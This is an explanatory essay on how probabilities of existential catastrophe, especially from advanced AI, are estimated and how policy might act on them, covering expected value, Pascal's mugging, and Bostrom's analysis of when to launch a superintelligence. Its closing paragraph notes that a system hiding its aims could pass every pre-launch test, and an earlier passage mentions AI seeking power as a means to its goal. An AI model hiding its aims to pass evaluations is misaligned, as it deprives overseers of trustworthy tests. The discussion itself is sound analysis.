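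The blogger Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to unique events, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him. Every election is unique in some respects, yet people still make useful election forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of AI risk lack justification, not that the estimates are meaningless, and they accept that better evidence could in theory provide that justification.

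Forecasters who defend such numbers reply that people who avoid them are still making estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", but one reader might take "negligible" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a billion. The two sometimes use numbers themselves. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which implies a figure of about 0.015%.

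Numbers can also expose a contradiction. Imagine a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million. She gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack in which AI shuts down a country's power grid, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate to 1 in 1,000. Then the futures with an attack already contribute

0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

to her risk, ten times her stated total. She has to change at least one of the three numbers. Without them, neither she nor anyone else would have noticed. Of course, a set of numbers can also be perfectly consistent and completely wrong.

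Unreliable high estimates are not evidence for a low one. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. In a footnote they argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom must prove that the danger is real. That is a reasonable principle for a government, but a rule about who has to produce the evidence does not make a catastrophe any less likely.

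### Good and bad estimates of the same hazard

Estimates for the same hazard can differ greatly in quality, so comparing "the asteroid estimate" with "the AI estimate" can mislead. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and found such differences within hazards as well as between them. They rated ten methods on four criteria, and the table shows six of those methods.

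| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument and similar reasoning | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple extrapolation from past data | Low | Low | High | Low |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
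| Adapting a detailed scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |

Beard and colleagues' ratings are informal, but they do not follow Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between past cases and personal judgement. They rate simple extrapolation from data as less rigorous than a survey of experts, because the choice of data and curve can determine the result. One of their examples is the dispute between Lipsitch and Fouchier over laboratory accidents. titotal argues similarly, about terrorism and AI, that past data are least reliable in the extreme range that matters for extinction.

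Estimates for natural hazards also vary in reliability. Some asteroid estimates come from detailed astronomical models, but the review also found one author who presented a good deal of evidence and then gave a personal conclusion without stating how the evidence led to it. For supervolcanoes, existential risk researchers often cite an estimate that many volcanologists consider too pessimistic. A researcher who compared two estimates for extreme solar storms could conclude only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

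Every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on subjective opinion, compared with 45% of all sources. Beard and colleagues recommended more structured methods, in which experts explain their reasons, hear objections and revise their answers. The 2022 tournament later followed much of this advice, but the participants still disagreed, so a better procedure could not make up for the missing evidence.

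Structured methods can also change what experts will consider. In unpublished interviews that Beard and colleagues describe, Manheim asked specialists about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, and they tended to dismiss the idea. He then asked for a fundamental reason why it could not happen and had them work out what properties the disease would need. By the end, only one still called it impossible, and that person now gave a reason. The interviews probably produced more thoughtful answers, although imagining a disaster in detail can also make it seem more likely than it is.

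The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) summarises Seth Baum's paper replying to the review. Baum noticed that the methods with the best results are generally the hardest to use, as the table shows, so a small research group will be tempted by quick calculations whose flaws are easy to miss. He also stressed that a probability means little without a threshold of severity. Beard and colleagues counted any event at least as bad as the collapse of civilisation, while others count only extinction.

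Baum questions whether people always need a number. If a measure would reduce a danger and had no drawbacks, it would be worth taking whatever the size of the risk. This weakens the claim that leaving a hazard out of the table amounts to calling it zero. A foundation can fund work on AI because it finds the arguments serious, without first deciding whether the risk is 1% or 10%, though it will still need some way to compare hazards when it doesn't have enough money for all of them.

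Putting good and bad estimates in one ranking creates a further problem. Imagine five hazards that nobody can measure, each with a true probability of 1 in 10,000. Each estimate is equally likely to be 100 times too high or 100 times too low. The chance that at least one is too high is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

so the list will almost certainly be headed by a danger at 1 in 100. A sixth hazard with the same true probability, which scientists have measured accurately, will appear far below it. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It is a reason to distrust the top of any such list, including nanotechnology in 2002 and AI in 2020, though it can't tell us whether a particular estimate is too high. The usual correction moves the less reliable estimates towards a prior, and people disagree about the prior.

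### Where the comparison breaks down

Every estimate has to cover three steps: a danger arises, it becomes a global disaster, and people never recover. The kind of support for the estimate changes from one step to the next.

| Step | Asteroid | Engineered pathogen | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger arises | Telescope surveys and orbits | Accident reports and a few attacks | Tests of current systems, and judgement about later ones |
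| It becomes a global disaster | Climate models with little data to check them | Extrapolation from smaller events | Judgement |
| Nobody survives, or civilisation never recovers | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement |

For Narayanan and Kapoor, equal treatment is unjustified from the first row of the table, once a government uses the AI figure to restrict what people may do. For Deutsch, it is unjustified wherever the outcome depends on future discoveries, which covers most of the table outside the calculation of orbits. The essay on non-canonical probabilities implies that it is unjustified wherever reasonable people disagree about what an observation would mean. For AI, that disagreement begins in the first row, over machines more powerful than today's. Beard and colleagues would compare the methods behind two numbers before comparing the hazards. Ord can accept much of this and still defend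 a common scale for setting rough priorities, but he can't defend the same margin of error for every row.

The most important difference is that the asteroid estimate has an upper bound. Multiplying the 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision by the probabilities of the later steps can only make it smaller, so the existential risk from undiscovered 1 km asteroids cannot exceed that figure, however many people would survive the resulting winter.

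Accident records do not put a useful upper limit on the risk from pathogens. At the highest rate that Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered, 0.8% a year, dangerous research would have a 55% chance of causing a pandemic within a century, so the low estimates of extinction depend entirely on the steps between a pandemic and extinction. The same is true of AI. People may well build very capable systems this century, and no measurement shows that the chance of losing control of them is small.

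The ceiling of 1 in 100,000 on the risk from asteroids of this size makes it easier to defend the claim that AI is the greater risk than to say how much greater. To rank AI below these asteroids, a person would have to put its existential risk below that ceiling. Some superforecasters did give figures that low for extinction, but their median of 0.38% was 380 times the ceiling. Ord's ratio of 100,000 to one is much less secure. If between one in ten and one in a thousand large impacts would cause extinction, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates would make AI anywhere from 2,500 to 12 million times as likely as an asteroid to wipe out humanity.

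## Acting on uncertain extinction estimates

Two people may agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% and still disagree about whether governments should restrict AI. The right decision also depends on how much people stand to lose, what prevention would cost and who would pay for it.

### A small chance of a vast loss

Economists often compare options by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, so a 10% chance of losing $1,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $100. For a 1% chance that everyone now alive will die, the method gives

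0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million expected deaths

Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a 1% risk of extinction from AI would seem to call for drastic measures, such as spending far more on AI safety or even stopping AI development. They warn against acting on this estimate because they think nobody has a sound basis for it.

The expected loss is far larger if it includes people who might be born in the future. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, quotes a claim that Bostrom made in 2013: cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 times as much as a million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so the claim holds if the future could contain at least 10¹⁶ lives:

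10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ = 100 × 1,000,000

With a future of that size, a one in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction is worth as much as saving a million people for certain. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking Bostrom's claim literally.

The number of future lives makes no difference when people choose between reducing two extinction risks. Suppose $10 million spent on asteroid surveys would cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million, and the same money spent on disease monitoring would cut it by 1 in 10 million. Disease monitoring is ten times better whether extinction would mean the loss of 8 billion lives or 10¹⁶. The number matters only when people compare preventing extinction with other good causes, such as clean water, and a figure as large as 10¹⁶ then outweighs almost everything else.

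### The "okay outcome" rule

In 2002 Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb for moral action that he called Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster.

Bostrom contrasted maxipok with maximin, the better-known rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Vacuum decay that began in a distant galaxy could destroy us at any time, so the worst case of every action is extinction. Under maximin, we should therefore do whatever would be most enjoyable if the end were near.

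Maxipok has its own problem, because it treats all okay outcomes alike. If one policy had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster but left billions of people poor, and another had an 89.9% chance and ended poverty, anyone following the rule strictly would have to choose the first. Bostrom did not want people to follow it strictly and said there are clearly other moral aims, but he gave no method for weighing them against a small change in risk.

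Bostrom also thought such high stakes could justify war as a last resort. In his example, a laboratory has built an advanced nanotechnology machine that others will soon be able to copy, and dangerous self-replicating robots are much easier to make than defences against them. If a country refused to regulate the technology and persuasion failed, he thought other countries could justifiably attack it even if it had not used violence, because the first visible demonstration of the danger might be the end of the world.

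The example assumes that a catastrophe is very likely without an attack, so it was not a call to attack anyone in 2002. But nanotechnology weapons were then at the top of Bostrom's list of dangers, and twenty years later they had almost disappeared from such lists. A government that had gone to war over them might have killed many people to prevent something that was not going to happen.

### Pascal's mugging

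Yudkowsky described the underlying problem in a 2007 blog post and named it Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill more simulated people than could be written out in ordinary digits. He is almost certainly lying, but if the victim gives his story any probability above zero, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile.

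Bostrom turned the problem into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a reward in return. Whenever Pascal doubts him, the mugger promises more. Suppose Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 10¹⁵, and the mugger promises 10¹⁸ extra days of happy life. Pascal's expected gain is

10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁸ = 1,000 days

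which is worth more than a wallet. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom thought people should pay. They presented the case as a puzzle for anyone who makes decisions by expected value.

Critics say that people who worry about AI are falling for the same trick. The usual reply is that the estimates are not tiny. Ord put the risk at 10%, Carlsmith first at 5% and later at more than 10%, and even the superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.38%. Such odds are worth taking seriously without counting an astronomical number of future lives, since a 0.38% chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

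That reply works only for someone who gives the estimates some trust. Suppose you think there is a one in ten chance that a 5% estimate is roughly right, and that otherwise the risk is negligible. Your own estimate should then be

0.1 × 5% = 0.5%

which is still not tiny. If you give the 5% only a one in 10,000 chance of being right, your estimate falls to 1 in 200,000, and the case for costly action again depends on very large stakes. Moderate doubt is therefore no reason to ignore AI risk, but extreme doubt might be, and we have no past cases that would tell us how much doubt is right.

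A single donation or law would also change the risk only slightly, even if the risk is large. This alone doesn't make acting on the risk a case of Pascal's mugging. One vote almost never decides an election, but many votes together do, and many people working on AI safety might similarly remove much of the danger. Pascal's mugging is different because paying the mugger more times would not make his story more believable.

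A more serious difficulty is that people may not know whether a measure would help or do harm. Suppose a law has a 51% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, its expected benefit is

(0.51 − 0.49) × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 200 million lives

If the two percentages are reversed, the law results in 200 million lives lost instead. Nobody can judge a law's effects that precisely. This applies to AI, since Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting its development would probably increase existential risk.

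### Who has to justify the risk

Donors can spend their own money on a hunch, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can't impose burdensome rules on that basis, because they have to justify those rules to the people they burden. Their example is a ban on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and change. Small companies and researchers who rely on these models would lose a great deal, and a government would have to convince them that an uncertain future danger justified the sacrifice. An expert estimate of 5% would not be enough unless the experts could also show how they got the number.

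Leaving AI companies alone also imposes a risk on people. If that risk is 1%, a company that builds a dangerous system exposes 8 billion people to it, and hardly any of them have agreed. Häggström therefore wants informed consent. He accepts that requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence.

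Both sides want the people affected to hear good reasons, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect them from those who would restrict AI, while Häggström expects them from those who would build it. Societies already use both rules. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, while a publisher does not have to show that a book is harmless. Superintelligence seems closer to the medicine, because a mistake could kill people who never chose to use it. But much of today's AI is closer to the book, and a law meant for superintelligence could easily restrict today's AI too.

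### What governments tell the public

A 2022 American law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, called for separate estimates, where credible ones were possible, of how likely each major threat is and how much harm it would do, along with the uncertainties. The resulting assessment, which RAND published in 2024, covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change and AI.

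The British government scores dangers by likelihood and impact. In its 2023 National Risk Register, it estimated a 5% to 25% chance over five years of a pandemic that could kill up to 840,000 people in the UK. Even with that many deaths, about 99% of the population would survive. The government classed AI as a long-term "chronic" risk, a category it did not score this way.

Leaving out a number avoids false precision, but readers may take the omission to mean that the risk is small. It would be better to print the odds with a judgement of the evidence behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who argue that two estimates with the same odds can call for different decisions, depending partly on how good the evidence is and how widely reasonable people disagree. For a collision with an undiscovered 1 km asteroid, a government could print "1 in 100,000 this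 century, good evidence". For extinction caused by AI, it could print "0.25% to 12% among the middle half of surveyed experts, weak evidence".

### Measures that help at any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. One of their readers added that such policies should also work if the risk is high.

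In his 2002 paper, Bostrom suggested more money for mapping asteroids, a public watchdog to review dangerous physics experiments, and better disease monitoring and stocks of medicine. He thought the spending on disease would probably be worthwhile even if nobody cared about extinction, because it would also help against ordinary epidemics.

Suppose that inspecting AI systems would remove 1% of the risk but use money that could have saved 1,000 lives in hospitals. A long ban on advanced AI would remove half of the risk but lead to 10 million deaths by delaying new medicines. The table shows the expected net number of lives each policy would save, counting only the 8 billion people alive today.

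| Chance that AI kills everyone | Inspections | Long ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | −920 | −10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | +7,000 | −9.6 million |
| 1% | +799,000 | +30 million |
| 10% | +8 million | +390 million |

Inspections are worthwhile if the risk is at least 1 in 80,000, so people with very different risk estimates could still support them. The ban is worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.25%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would just justify it, but half that estimate would not.

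But inspections would not satisfy someone who puts the risk at 10%, because almost all of that risk would remain. Broadly acceptable measures are a good place to start, but people will still have to decide later whether to take expensive ones.

### Whose values set the priorities

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the field's priorities depend heavily on its values. They described a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise total well-being, no matter who has it or when) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future matter most in today's choices). People who hold all three beliefs would favour a vast, technologically advanced future and see anything that might prevent it as the worst possible disaster.

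They also criticised the field for neglecting established ways of assessing risk. Disaster researchers consider the hazard, how many people are exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and how they respond. Strong buildings, for example, may reduce an earthquake's death toll from thousands to almost none. A ranked list of asteroids, viruses and AI covers only the hazards, so it doesn't show that better food reserves or hospitals might help against several of them.

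Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, builds on their work in a much harsher survey of speculation about AI. He calls speculative AI "utterly frivolous but not harmless". He repeats their points that expected value is hard to use when probabilities are barely known, and that most existential risk scholars are white men from wealthy Western countries. He also thinks warnings about extinction suit the largest AI companies, which can present themselves as the only ones responsible enough to hold a licence.

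Grba's best example of harm is a 2019 paper by Bostrom on technologies that could let small groups destroy civilisation. Bostrom described one possible defence, a worldwide surveillance system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Grba objects that the idea could help authoritarian governments. The worry is reasonable, because a government that took the danger seriously might build the system and then use it for other purposes.

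Some of the criticism is weaker. Grba sees no reason why a program with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom never claimed it would. In his argument from instrumental convergence, power is only a means to whatever goal the machine already has. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field dismisses the option of stopping a technology, but that is no longer true of everyone in it, since MIRI now wants to stop AI development altogether.

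Defenders can add that the motives of researchers and companies don't show whether a danger is real, and that nobody has to be a transhumanist or a longtermist to worry about extinction, since the death of everyone now alive would be reason enough. But values still matter a great deal to what people should do about the risk, and Bostrom has recently given the clearest example.

### Bostrom's surgery and Yudkowsky's asteroid

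In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch a superintelligence if they care only about those alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease soon will. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases.

He starts with a simple choice between launching now and never launching. People have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

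(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. These are the points at which average life expectancy breaks even, not risks that a sensible person would accept. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately.

He then lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. He works out the best delay for risks from 1% to 99% rather than choosing a single estimate. The table gives some of his results.

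| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | 1% risk now | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | Launch now | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

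With a 10% yearly cut, people who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 5% don't need to settle the question, because they should do the same thing either way. They do need to settle whether it is 5% or 50%, because those estimates call for very different actions.

The delays balance the safety gained by waiting against the chance of dying before the launch. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to about 19%, whatever its starting level. Waiting another year would then lower the risk by about two percentage points. But people would have a 2.5% chance of dying that year and missing a launch with an 81% chance of success, which is also a loss of about two points.

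The best time to launch depends on how long a person has left to live. By the same calculation, someone with 10 years left should want to launch once the risk falls to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict between the old or sick and the young and healthy.

Counting future generations changes the answer much more. Take a risk of 5% that falls by a tenth each year, for which Bostrom's table says to launch now. Waiting one year would lower the risk by half a percentage point. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, that is worth

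0.005 × 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10¹³ lives

against about 62 million deaths during the year. Someone who counts those lives should wait, and go on waiting for a long time. Bostrom had himself shown in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile on this view. Cremer and Kemp were therefore right that values shape priorities, but giving up longtermism does not necessarily make people more careful with AI. In this case it makes them readier to gamble.

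Bostrom says explicitly that his analysis leaves out future generations, and in a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he adds that a full judgement would have to consider other important factors. Häggström thinks these caveats let Bostrom disown the conclusion whenever someone objects, while politicians and AI companies may still act on it. He also doubts that most people would risk everyone's death for a chance to live to 1,000, and objects that the analysis excludes his own concern for future generations.

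Yudkowsky answered with a parable called the "Asteroid of Immortality". According to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, he compared advanced AI to an asteroid heading for Earth, and Bostrom's reasoning to that of a cult that expects the asteroid to bring eternal life. The heart surgery and asteroid analogies start from different assumptions. Patients have good reason to think that heart surgery can work because surgeons have done it many times, but nobody has a similar reason to expect anything good from an asteroid.

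The essay is only partly right that Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how to frame the decision rather than about the size of the risk. If the risk is 99% and research can't reduce it, the best choice in Bostrom's own table is never to launch, which is close to Yudkowsky's position. But if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best choice in Bostrom's calculation is to launch after 16 years at a risk of 19%, and few people who accept the asteroid comparison would agree to that.

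### Deciding as the evidence comes in

Bostrom also considers the case where people can test the system before launching it, so they need a policy for responding to the results rather than a fixed launch date. In his example, the risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, each equally likely, so the average is 50%. He assumes that the chance of failing a test equals the risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. By Bayes's rule, a single pass lowers the average risk to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%.

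Under such a policy, people launch the system early if it keeps passing tests and wait longer if it keeps failing them. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, they should pause for a few months to a few years once the system exists, because researchers can learn much more from it than from its predecessors. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Tests are informative only if dangerous systems fail them more often than safe ones do, and a system that hid its aims could pass every time. Even a good test is useful only if developers are willing to delay a launch when a system fails it, and a company racing its competitors may not be.
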